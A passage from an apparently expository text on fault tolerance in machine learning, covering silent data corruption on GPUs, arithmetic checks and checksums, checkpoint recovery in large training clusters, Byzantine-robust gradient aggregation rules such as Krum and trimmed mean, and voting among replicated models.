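For example, suppose the vector is (4, 3) and the first number is the evidence for the right word. The vector's size is 5, so normalisation turns the first number into 4/5 = 0.8. If a head that contributed 1 to the first number fails, the vector becomes (3, 3). Dividing by the old size would give 0.6, a loss of 0.2. But the new size is only about 4.24, so the result is about 0.71, and normalisation has made up for about half the loss.

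The same normalisation step can make a very large wrong value more destructive. Suppose the vector has a third number, normally 0, and a flipped bit changes it to 32,768. The vector's size is now also about 32,768, so normalisation reduces the evidence for the right word from 0.8 to about 0.0001. The other parts of the network still send the right values, but they have almost no influence on the output.

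## Detecting faults and turning wrong values into missing ones

The 32,768 in that example ruins the output only because it enters the calculation. If the chip detected the error and sent 0 instead, the evidence for the right word would stay at 0.8. A missing value removes only its own contribution from a weighted sum, so a check that replaces wrong values with missing ones makes a network much easier to protect.

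The same amount of redundancy can also handle more missing values than wrong ones. The remainder code from earlier represents each number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3, 5, 7 and 11, so 8 becomes 2, 3, 1, 8. Any two remainders are enough to identify the number, so the code still works if the other two are missing. But it can correct only one wrong remainder. If faults change the last two to 3, the receiver gets 2, 3, 3, 3. The number 3 matches three of these remainders and 8 matches only two, so the receiver decodes the wrong number. Similarly, tolerating f failures among replicated machines takes f + 1 replicas if the failures are fail-stop and 2f + 1 if they are Byzantine.

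### Building a processor that stops

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on processors that halt after any internal failure, before its effects become visible. Real processors do not do this, so Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, worked out how to approximate a fail-stop processor with several ordinary ones. Together they must halt instead of exposing a wrong result, let other processors detect that they have halted, and keep part of their storage readable so that another processor can take over the work.

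To withstand k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program, and 2k + 1 processors each hold a copy of the storage. When the program writes to storage, the storage processors compare the k + 1 requests and carry out the write if all of them are identical. Otherwise they halt the program and record the failure where other processors can read it. Comparison needs only k + 1 copies because at least one of them still works, so the copies can't all request the same wrong write. Storage needs 2k + 1 copies because it must keep supplying correct values, which requires a majority of working copies. The storage processors must also agree on which requests they received, which is the Byzantine generals' problem with signatures.

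An application that needs ten processors and must survive one failure requires eleven fail-stop processors. Each uses two ordinary processors to run its program, and all eleven can share three storage processors if those are fast enough, for a total of 25. This design only approximates fail-stop behavior, because enough failures in any finite amount of hardware can disable the checks.

### Detecting that a processor has stopped

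In an asynchronous system, a process that has halted looks the same as a slow one. Chandra and Toueg handled this by letting the failure detector make mistakes. Every process regularly sends the others a message that it is still running, and keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed. If process p receives no message from process q within a time limit, p adds q to its list. If a message from q arrives later, p removes q and extends the time limit for q. Suppose the limit starts at 1 second and doubles after each mistake, while messages can take up to 3 seconds. After two mistakes the limit is 4 seconds, and p no longer wrongly suspects q.

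If most processes work, such a detector is good enough for consensus when it meets two conditions. Each crashed process must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one working process, and from some point on, there must be at least one working process that no other working process suspects. This does not contradict the impossibility proof of Fischer and colleagues, because no algorithm can guarantee both conditions in a fully asynchronous system. In practice, the conditions only have to hold long enough for the processes to reach a decision. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the processes may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions.

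Clusters that train language models also use time limits. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that operators often identify faulty machines by waiting for a time-out and ending the training processes, which can waste a lot of GPU time. But a time-out detects only missing messages, and a GPU that miscalculates still sends its results on time, so detecting that fault requires checking the values.

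### Checking arithmetic with remainders

McCourt and colleagues envision a chip that checks its own arithmetic. The chip saves energy by running at a voltage too low for perfect reliability, since the energy needed to switch a logic gate grows with the square of the voltage. To catch errors, it keeps each number's remainder after division by a small number and does every calculation on the remainders as well.

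With 7 as the divisor, 12 and 13 leave remainders of 5 and 6. Since 5 × 6 = 30 leaves a remainder of 2, the product of 12 and 13 must also leave 2. The correct product, 156, passes this check because 156 = 22 × 7 + 2. In binary, 156 is 10011100. If a fault flips the second bit from the left, the result becomes 220, which leaves 3, so the check detects the fault.

The check always detects a single flipped bit in the result. Flipping one bit changes a number by a power of two, here 64, and no power of two is divisible by 7, so the remainder changes. Two flips can go undetected. For example, if they turn 156 into 149, the result changes by 7 and the remainder is still 2. A flipped bit in an input can also go undetected if it occurs after the chip has calculated the input's remainder. If a fault turns 12 × 14 into 13 × 14, the check can't detect it because both products are multiples of 7.

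Detection adds little overhead because the remainders are small. The number of adders in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 12-bit multiplier needs roughly 144 and a 3-bit one roughly nine. McCourt and colleagues put the overhead in such a case at a few percent. Correction is harder because a failed check doesn't identify which bit is wrong. If one bit of 220 has flipped, the right answer could be 156 or 212, both of which leave a remainder of 2. Choosing between them takes more remainders and a procedure for reconstructing the number, which could easily require more computation than the multiplication itself.

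The chip therefore discards the block of four products that failed the check instead of trying to correct the error. This turns a Byzantine failure into an omission failure, and the chip relies on the fault-hardened model to tolerate the missing products.

The simulations assumed that the check detects every error, which may be optimistic. A model with 50 million parameters needs roughly ten million checks per token, so at a fault rate of 1%, about 100,000 blocks per token would produce wrong results. Checks with 7, 11 and 13 together would accept one random result in 1,001, so about 100 wrong values per token would go undetected. That number would be far lower if most errors were single flipped bits, but even a few large wrong values might badly affect the output of a model hardened only against missing ones.

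### Checksums for matrix products

Software can add a similar check on chips that have none. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published the standard method for matrix products in 1984. Take the product

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the two rows of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by the second matrix gives (62, 72). The rows of the product must add up to the same two numbers. If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error. In a second check, on the rows, the first row would add up to 49 instead of 41. Together, the two checks show that the entry in the first row and second column is 8 too large, so the program can correct it.

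For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the product takes a billion multiplications and each checksum only about a million. The saving disappears when a language model generates text for a single user, because it processes one token at a time. The first matrix then has only one row, so adding up its rows changes nothing and the check repeats the whole multiplication. Adding up the columns of the weight matrix in advance avoids this. It can also help detect weights that are damaged later. A checksum calculated from the damaged matrix can't reveal them, because both sides of the comparison would use the same wrong weight.

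In their fault-injection study of language models, Huang and colleagues put checksums only on layers that keep the vector the same length or shorten it, because errors in layers that lengthen it do less harm. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss, although the protected layers do only about 31% of the matrix arithmetic.

#### Rounding errors

Remainders of integers must match exactly, but most neural networks use rounded numbers, so even a chip without faults produces small mismatches. The format bfloat16 can store numbers near 1,000 only in steps of 4. If a checksum adds up 1,000 such numbers, their combined rounding error is typically about 36, which would hide a fault that changed one of them by 10. Raising the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms hides more faults.

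Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, reduced this noise by calculating the checksum from the 32-bit values that modern GPUs produce when adding up products, before the result is rounded to 16 bits. In tests with injected errors about as large as the usual 32-bit mismatch, this version detected 98% of the errors and the 16-bit version detected none. The 16-bit version needed errors roughly 10,000 times larger to do as well.

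They also found a checksum for attention. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so the total gradient stays the same when backpropagation spreads each token's gradient over the other tokens in these proportions. Comparing the totals before and after takes little computation and also reveals many errors in the steps that calculated the weights.

### Limiting values to a plausible range

A simpler method checks whether each value lies within a plausible range. Suppose a layer's values normally lie between −10 and 10, and a flipped bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Reducing the wrong value to 10 leaves an error of 9.5, while replacing it with 0 leaves an error of 0.5. Either way, the limit provides the bounded transmission that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had to assume.

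A range check takes only one or two comparisons per value, but it misses any error within the range. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a defective GPU whose errors in a matrix product were smaller than 0.001. The range also has to include the largest correct values. Newhouse and colleagues saw a value of 148,480 in one transformer, and a single limit high enough to allow it would also let an erroneous 32,768 pass. Separate limits for each layer help, but the designer has to measure them on realistic inputs.

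A number format with a small range, such as 8-bit integers, can also act as a limit. Huang and colleagues used it in one sensitive type of layer:

| Task | Layer format | Accuracy without a fault | Accuracy with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 16-bit | 85.2% | 81.8% |
| ARC | 8-bit integer | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| BoolQ | 16-bit | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| BoolQ | 8-bit integer | 82.9% | 81.7% |

The integers reduce the damage from a fault but slightly lower accuracy on every run without a fault. By these figures, they would raise overall accuracy only if faults affected more than 39% of runs on ARC or 31% on BoolQ. On hardware where faults are rare, a check that leaves correct results unchanged is the better choice.

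### Doing the calculation twice

The most general check is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Huang and colleagues propose doing this only for the first token of an answer, which in a multiple-choice test is the answer itself. Models store intermediate results for the earlier part of the prompt, so repeating the first token requires reprocessing only the prompt's last token. If the two tokens differ, the program discards the run and starts again.

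In tests with one-time calculation errors, this method detected 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy, and it lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted stored intermediate results that both attempts then used. A damaged weight would also affect both attempts, and the method doesn't check later tokens for errors. It suits models that always choose the most probable token, because a model that picks tokens at random could produce two different tokens without any fault.

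Both attempts run on the same chip, whereas Schneider put the copies on separate processors so that they would fail independently. A chip that made the same mistake both times would pass the check, but many defective GPUs are less consistent. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, only one run went visibly wrong.

Repeating all the arithmetic in training would normally double the work. However, training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them during backpropagation, so they already repeat some of the arithmetic. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, used this recalculation and idle GPU time to run every operation twice, with an overhead of 3% to 14% in tests on up to 32 GPUs.

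Lei and colleagues compare the original and recalculated results where the training program already produces both, which adds even less overhead. They reduce each set of results to a short fingerprint. A healthy GPU gives exactly the same bits both times, so any difference reveals an error. Rounding is not a problem, but the method works only if the program always adds numbers in the same order. When ordinary checksums flag a suspicious result, they save it and repeat the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. They count a mismatch as a fault only if the repeat confirms it.

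### How often hardware is silently wrong

A hardware error that produces a wrong value without warning is usually called silent data corruption. In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta drew attention to it by reporting that some processors in their data centres miscalculated while appearing healthy. Google's engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

Lei and colleagues measured the rate on GPUs during language model training at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours, their system found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without the checks.

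Other companies' figures are similar. Zheng and colleagues cite a report from Meta of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours in training on 16,000 GPUs. About 1.4% of those failures were due to silent corruption, or one every week and a bit. They also cite Google, which sees such an event every one to two weeks in its clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the hardware differs and a company that counts only interrupted jobs misses errors that don't interrupt a job.

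Even 18 may be too low, since Lei and colleagues checked only a sample of the matrix products to limit the slowdown to 0.86%. However, when they repeated whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes, they found only one more faulty GPU, whose error lay outside the part of the model that their system covers. The slowdown added about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 per incident found. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is less than two hours of training per incident, which is worthwhile if the alternative is days of training on corrupted values.

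#### Which parts fail, and when

Nearly all the confirmed errors occurred during calculation. Memory chips and network links usually use error-correcting codes, while arithmetic units have fewer built-in checks. Lei and colleagues found no corruption from communication and traced one case to memory, where a single bit flipped without triggering the memory's protection.

All the incidents they found came from lasting defects that recurred on the same GPUs, at intervals from seconds to days. Restarting one GPU made it pass every diagnostic test, but the fault returned a month later. Zheng and colleagues found that defects often develop with age. Only 25% of their cases appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. This is a problem for the calculations in earlier sections that assume independent faults at a constant rate, because a few GPUs cause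 nearly all the errors and more GPUs develop defects over time.

These defects are also hard to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues reran the exact computation that had raised an alarm on each defective GPU. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others only once in 100 million attempts. Some failed only for certain operations or ranges of input values, so a GPU could pass a general stress test and still corrupt a particular model.

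#### Finding the faulty GPU

When something looks wrong in a training job, Zheng and colleagues' system splits the cluster into two halves that process the same data and compares their results bit by bit. This narrows the fault down to a group of GPUs. The job can then resume without that group while the system looks for the first operation whose result differs. They compared this with other methods, on real defective GPUs and with injected faults:

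| Method | Defective GPUs detected | Injected faults detected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | not tested | runs offline |
| Watching the loss and gradient size | 25% | 16–17% | none |
| Range limits on training statistics | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Repeating the training steps | 100% | 91% | 3.9% |

The 100% may result from how the test set was chosen. The set seems to consist of the 40 GPUs that the system itself had identified in production. If so, the system could not have missed any. The 91% is a fairer estimate.

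A more serious limitation is that the system starts only after someone notices a problem. In Lei and colleagues' data, five out of six incidents gave no visible sign, so it would miss most of them. The two approaches complement each other because continuous checks detect that something is wrong and repeating the training steps locates the fault.

Watching the loss is an unreliable way to detect silent data corruption because the effects vary widely. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) injected faults into matrix multiplications and found that the result can look like harmless noise or make the loss spike, diverge or stop improving. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues) used machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service and showed that a model's weights can drift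 far from their correct values while its loss still looks normal. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* adds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Some silent errors cause a crash, but only after a wrong value has spread. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a GPU miscounted tokens and the program stopped at a later step because two sizes no longer matched. The code at that step was correct, so the error message pointed engineers to the wrong place. A fail-stop processor would have halted before the wrong count reached the rest of the program.

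Once a check has confirmed a fault, operators can get much of the benefit of fail-stop hardware by removing the GPU and restarting the job from a saved copy of the model, which takes the place of Schneider's stable storage. Errors may spread to other GPUs before the faulty one halts, but restarting from a copy saved before the fault discards them. In Lei and colleagues' deployment, removing faulty GPUs also seems to have made later errors rarer. There were 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

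### Correct arithmetic, wrong answers

All these checks test whether the hardware carried out the calculation correctly, not whether the answer is true. Lei and colleagues' system once raised an alarm because of a software bug that had overwritten memory, but only because the bug made two runs of the same calculation differ. A model that has learned something false gives the same false answer both times, so comparing the runs would not reveal the error.

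In tests by Huang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi model got 14.8% of the ARC science questions wrong when there were no faults. One calculation error per run, introduced while the model produced its first token, raised this to 18.2%. A perfect detector could at best bring the error rate back down to 14.8%. The remaining wrong answers come from correct arithmetic, so they would pass a remainder check, a checksum and any number of repetitions on healthy hardware.

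## Failing machines during distributed training

Large models train on thousands of machines for weeks or months, so some machines will fail before training ends. The failing parts are computers that exchange messages, as in the original theory of fault tolerance.

In data-parallel training, every worker has a copy of the model and its own share of the examples. At each step, it uses backpropagation to calculate a gradient, a vector with one number per weight. A server combines the workers' gradients and updates the weights:

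$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, F(V_1, \dots, V_n).$$

Here $x_t$ is the weights at step t, $V_i$ is worker i's gradient and γ is the step size. F is the aggregation rule, normally the average. In large clusters, the GPUs usually compute the average among themselves without a server, which gives the same result. A worker may be one GPU or thousands of GPUs that share one copy of a large model.

### Crashes and checkpoints

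If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average for most GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about a decade. At 100,000 hours per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one every hour on average. Networks, disks and software fail too, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes.

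In ordinary training, one crash stops every machine, because each step averages the gradients from all of them. The machines usually all restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat the steps since then. If a step takes 20 seconds and the program saves every 100 steps, checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart. With a failure every 18 minutes on average, about one interval in six would pass without a crash.

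*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a system that reduces the work lost to machine failures by saving a checkpoint at every step, which slowed training by less than 0.9%. The system stores the copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together and keeps tested spare machines running. When it cannot quickly find the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspected machines so that thousands of GPUs aren't left waiting. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

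Restarting also takes longer in larger clusters. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes, which would leave eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Some of those eight minutes would go to repeating lost steps.

### Continuing without the failed machines

Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. The others detect its absence after 60 seconds, agree on which replicas are still healthy and continue training without it.

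The restarted replica copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others calculate the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step and receives the combined gradient like every other replica, so it ends the step with the same weights. It needs only the sum of the others' work, whereas a replica that has fallen behind in Schneider's state machine replication has to process the requests it missed. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's rule for crashed neurons, which counts a missing value as 0, works for the same reason.

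In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the interruption from ten minutes to three, which Salpekar and colleagues calculate would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. The gain depends on their estimate of one failure every 18 minutes. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, they measured 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. At that rate, if each server has eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, and the old method would already achieve about 80% productive time. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant effect.

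Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) loosens the coupling further. Groups of chips called learners train separately, and a central program regularly merges their weights. The program waits for a minimum number of learners to report, and waits a little longer for others only if this doesn't delay training, so it doesn't need to distinguish crashed learners from slow ones.

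In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, a chip failed every 13 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 18% of the time, or 40% if it could continue on fewer chips. Training with 16 learners did useful work 86% of the time. The resulting models were about as good as those from ordinary training, although the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

In tests of *Agora* (2026), a system for training over the internet, with models of about a billion parameters, quality fell only when fewer than about 85% of the workers took part in the averaging. Quality recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines. Results from different companies don't show which recovery method is best, and *FailBench* (2026) reports that no earlier study had compared such methods on the same cluster with the same failures.

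### Why averaging fails

A crash mostly delays training, but a wrong gradient can ruin the model. The classical defence against f faulty machines is to have 2f + 1 machines calculate every gradient and take a majority vote. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out that this repetition defeats the purpose of dividing up the work, and they look for an aggregation rule that works when each gradient is calculated only once. In their model, the server is reliable, up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, and the Byzantine workers know everything the others send.

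They first proved that no weighted sum is safe. Suppose the server calculates $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where no $\lambda_i$ is zero, and only worker n is Byzantine. To make the result equal any vector U, that worker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

Substituting this into the sum leaves only U, because all the other gradients cancel. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's lemma about neurons relies on the same property of sums, but a server can switch to a different kind of rule for combining gradients.

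For example, suppose the model has a single weight and five workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100. The mean is −19.2, so the server moves the weight a long way in the wrong direction, whereas the median is 1.0. A less conspicuous false value can also disrupt training. The other four values add up to 4.0, so sending −4 makes the mean 0 and stops training, while sending −9 makes the mean −1 and reverses the direction.

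### Krum

Real gradients are vectors, which have no natural order from which to take a median. The server could instead choose the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two Byzantine workers can defeat this rule together. Suppose five honest workers send values near 1 and the two Byzantine workers send −95 and −15. The sum of squared distances is about 7,680 for −15 and 9,470 for an honest value, so the server chooses −15, because the −95 has pulled the mean of the group towards it.

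Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores distant gradients. It has three steps:

1. For each gradient, find the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours to get the gradient's score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score.

In the example with five workers and f = 1, Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The two gradients of 1.0 each score 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, and 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02. The nearest neighbours of −100 are 0.9 and 1.0, so it scores about 20,382. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

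Of a gradient's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, at most f can be Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which guarantees at least one honest neighbour. It can still select a Byzantine gradient, but only if that gradient is close to honest ones. The requirement means that Krum needs at least five workers in total to tolerate one Byzantine worker, and seven to tolerate two. The 3f + 1 threshold from the Byzantine generals problem doesn't apply, because a single reliable server makes the decision.

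Krum's guarantee also requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient. The true gradient shrinks near the end of training, and Byzantine workers can then send harmful gradients that are hard to distinguish from noisy honest ones.

Krum uses only one machine's gradient, which wastes the work of the others. Multi-Krum averages several gradients with low scores, and engineers often prefer it because it gives better results. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with error bounds that are never worse than Krum's.

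### Median and trimmed mean

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two simpler rules that treat each coordinate of the gradient separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, removing one value from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.967. Both rules require more than half of the machines to be honest.

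They also calculated how much accuracy Byzantine workers must cost. If each of n workers has s examples from the same source, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\Big(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big).$$

The second term is the ordinary error from limited data. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, both terms in the brackets are 0.1, so the bound is twice what it would be without Byzantine workers. For losses with a single, well-defined minimum, the trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median also does if each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers.

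These rates can omit a strong dependence on the number of weights, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the noise, both rules can have an error √d times the best possible, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million weights.

### Honest workers disagree

Unlike working replicas, which produce the same output, honest workers compute different gradients because each has its own examples. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half the workers hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return 1 or −1, ignoring almost half the workers even though none is faulty.

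Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different workers held different digits:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

None of the workers in this test was Byzantine. The robust rules had largely learned the most common digits and ignored the others.

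An attacker can exploit this by copying one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much influence. The copies are genuine gradients, so no filter can identify them as false. When five of 25 workers copied an honest worker in a separate test with balanced data, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the median, and 93% with the plain mean. The mean did well only because the attackers sent no extreme values.

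Bucketing tries to reduce the differences between workers' gradients by averaging them in random groups before applying a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance between the rule's inputs, but one Byzantine worker corrupts its group's average, so the Byzantine share of the inputs can double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself. This reduces the differences every time.

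### Small deviations in many dimensions

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that the number of weights gives attackers another way to avoid detection. Suppose a gradient has a million coordinates, and honest values vary around the true one with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two honest gradients are then about √2,000,000 ≈ 1,414 apart. An attacker that sends the true gradient but adds 900 to one coordinate is only about √(1,000,000 + 900²) ≈ 1,345 from each honest gradient. Krum would select the attacker's gradient, even though one coordinate is wrong by 900 standard deviations.

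The coordinate-wise median would ignore the 900. Bulyan, a rule from El Mhamdi and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It selects gradients with a rule such as Krum, then averages only the values near the median in each coordinate. This reduces the attacker's leeway in proportion to 1/√d.

Attackers can also spread the damage over time. A bias smaller than the normal noise looks harmless at any one step, but it accumulates if it is repeated at every step. Momentum helps by having each worker send a running average of its recent gradients. The noise largely cancels out in this average, so honest workers send more similar values and a persistent bias is easier to detect. Momentum cannot remove differences that come from the workers' data, because those also persist.

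### The error floor

These lasting differences limit what any rule can achieve. Suppose ten workers are choosing a single number, and two of them may be Byzantine. Each worker's loss is the squared distance between that number and the value that best fits its own data. Two workers report a best value of 10, and eight report 0. If the two reporting 10 are honest and two of the others are Byzantine, the best choice for the eight honest workers is 2 × 10/8 = 2.5. If the two reporting 10 are Byzantine, the best choice is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever it chooses will be wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them. The proof that three generals cannot reliably reach agreement when one is a traitor uses the same kind of ambiguity.

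Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a general lower bound. Let $g_i$ be an honest worker's exact gradient and g the average over all honest workers. They describe the workers' disagreement with two constants, G and B:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|g_i - g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\|g\|^2 .$$

G limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, where g is zero, and B limits how quickly disagreement grows away from it. Allouah and colleagues proved that a method can guarantee an error ε in the final loss only if

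$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With 20 workers, the middle fraction in the second formula has these values:

| Byzantine workers | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no guarantee possible |

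The usual requirement of an honest majority is not always enough. When Allouah and colleagues gave each worker examples of only one digit, all four robust rules they tested failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

The bound describes the worst case, and other training runs can have less error. If one model suits every honest worker perfectly, G is 0 and the bound falls to 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the exact optimum if B is also small enough. Very large networks may come close to this case because they can fit every worker's examples. Sharing only part of the model can also reduce disagreement between workers. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), each worker keeps its own final layer, and the workers' gradients for the shared layers become more alike as training proceeds.

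#### The best current guarantees

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give guarantees for a whole class of rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. They describe each rule by a number κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients. With momentum, the average squared size of the gradient falls during training towards a floor of order

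$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Without momentum, the floor has a similar second term for gradient noise. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), and substituting it gives f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)f), which matches Allouah and colleagues' lower bound apart from constant factors. Nearest-neighbour mixing brings several rules within a constant factor of this κ, but with a larger κ the guarantee holds only up to a smaller share of Byzantine workers.

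Ruan and colleagues also proved that the floor is unavoidable for every κ. Their proof constructs the most harmful rule that κ allows, so a particular rule may do better. In experiments with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, momentum reduced the error, but never to the level reached by averaging only the honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (November 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a newer training method, whose error includes a term from disagreement that adjusting the step size or momentum cannot remove.

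### Who needs robust aggregation

A large laboratory that owns its machines has little reason to expect malicious workers, but some of its machines are faulty. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines after investigations that lasted from hours to days. Because gradients are averaged across workers, a single wrong gradient affects every copy of the model.

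Such a laboratory could easily meet the conditions for robust aggregation, because it can shuffle the data so that workers differ only by noise, and one bad GPU affects only one replica. But Krum and the median need every individual gradient, whereas the machines in Meta's system pass around running sums, which take less communication. Robust rules also discard correct information at every step, even when nothing is wrong. Repeating suspicious calculations on another machine seems better, and it would also expose a machine that an intruder had taken over, if the check covers the affected step.

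Protection is easier to justify in volunteer training, because anyone can join. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Meta's older Llama 2 model of similar size scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as much text.

The project used a validator instead of Krum or a median. The validator tests a sample of the contributions on small batches of text to see whether each one lowers the loss. It also compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helps expose participants who copy someone else's work. The system then scales the selected contributions by their median size and averages them. The scaling prevents any single participant from dominating the average, much like the bounded transmission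 that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assumed for neurons. These checks give no worst-case guarantee, because an update could lower the loss on the test batches and still do harm elsewhere.

The validator can make these checks because the organisers supply the data. For the same reason, the lower bounds do not apply to the project, since they assume that the server has no trusted examples of its own. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a server with the whole training set can overcome the problem of disagreeing workers, and name volunteer computing as a typical case.

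In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without revealing their data. The server cannot repeat their calculations and often has no representative examples for testing their updates, so it relies on an aggregation rule. The data also tend to differ widely between participants, which raises the error floor and lowers the share of Byzantine workers that any rule can tolerate. A rule strict enough to exclude an attacker may also exclude a hospital with unusual patients.

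## Replicating whole models and the problem of shared errors

Aggregation rules combine gradients during training. Operators can similarly give several trained models the same question and combine their answers, in which case the unit of failure is a whole model. The faults this protects against depend on whether the models are copies of one another.

### Copies and panels

Identical copies of a model on separate machines are replicas in Schneider's sense. If every copy picks the most probable token and all the machines round numbers the same way, the working copies give the same answer, so in a group of 2f + 1 copies they can outvote up to f that miscalculate. But the copies also share anything false the model has learned, so voting cannot correct the wrong answers the model gives on healthy hardware.

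A panel of different models is instead meant to outvote wrong answers that come from training. Some systems use both methods. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) gives the example of the Space Shuttle. Its four main flight computers ran the same software and could outvote a broken computer, while a fifth ran independently written software in case the other four shared a bug.

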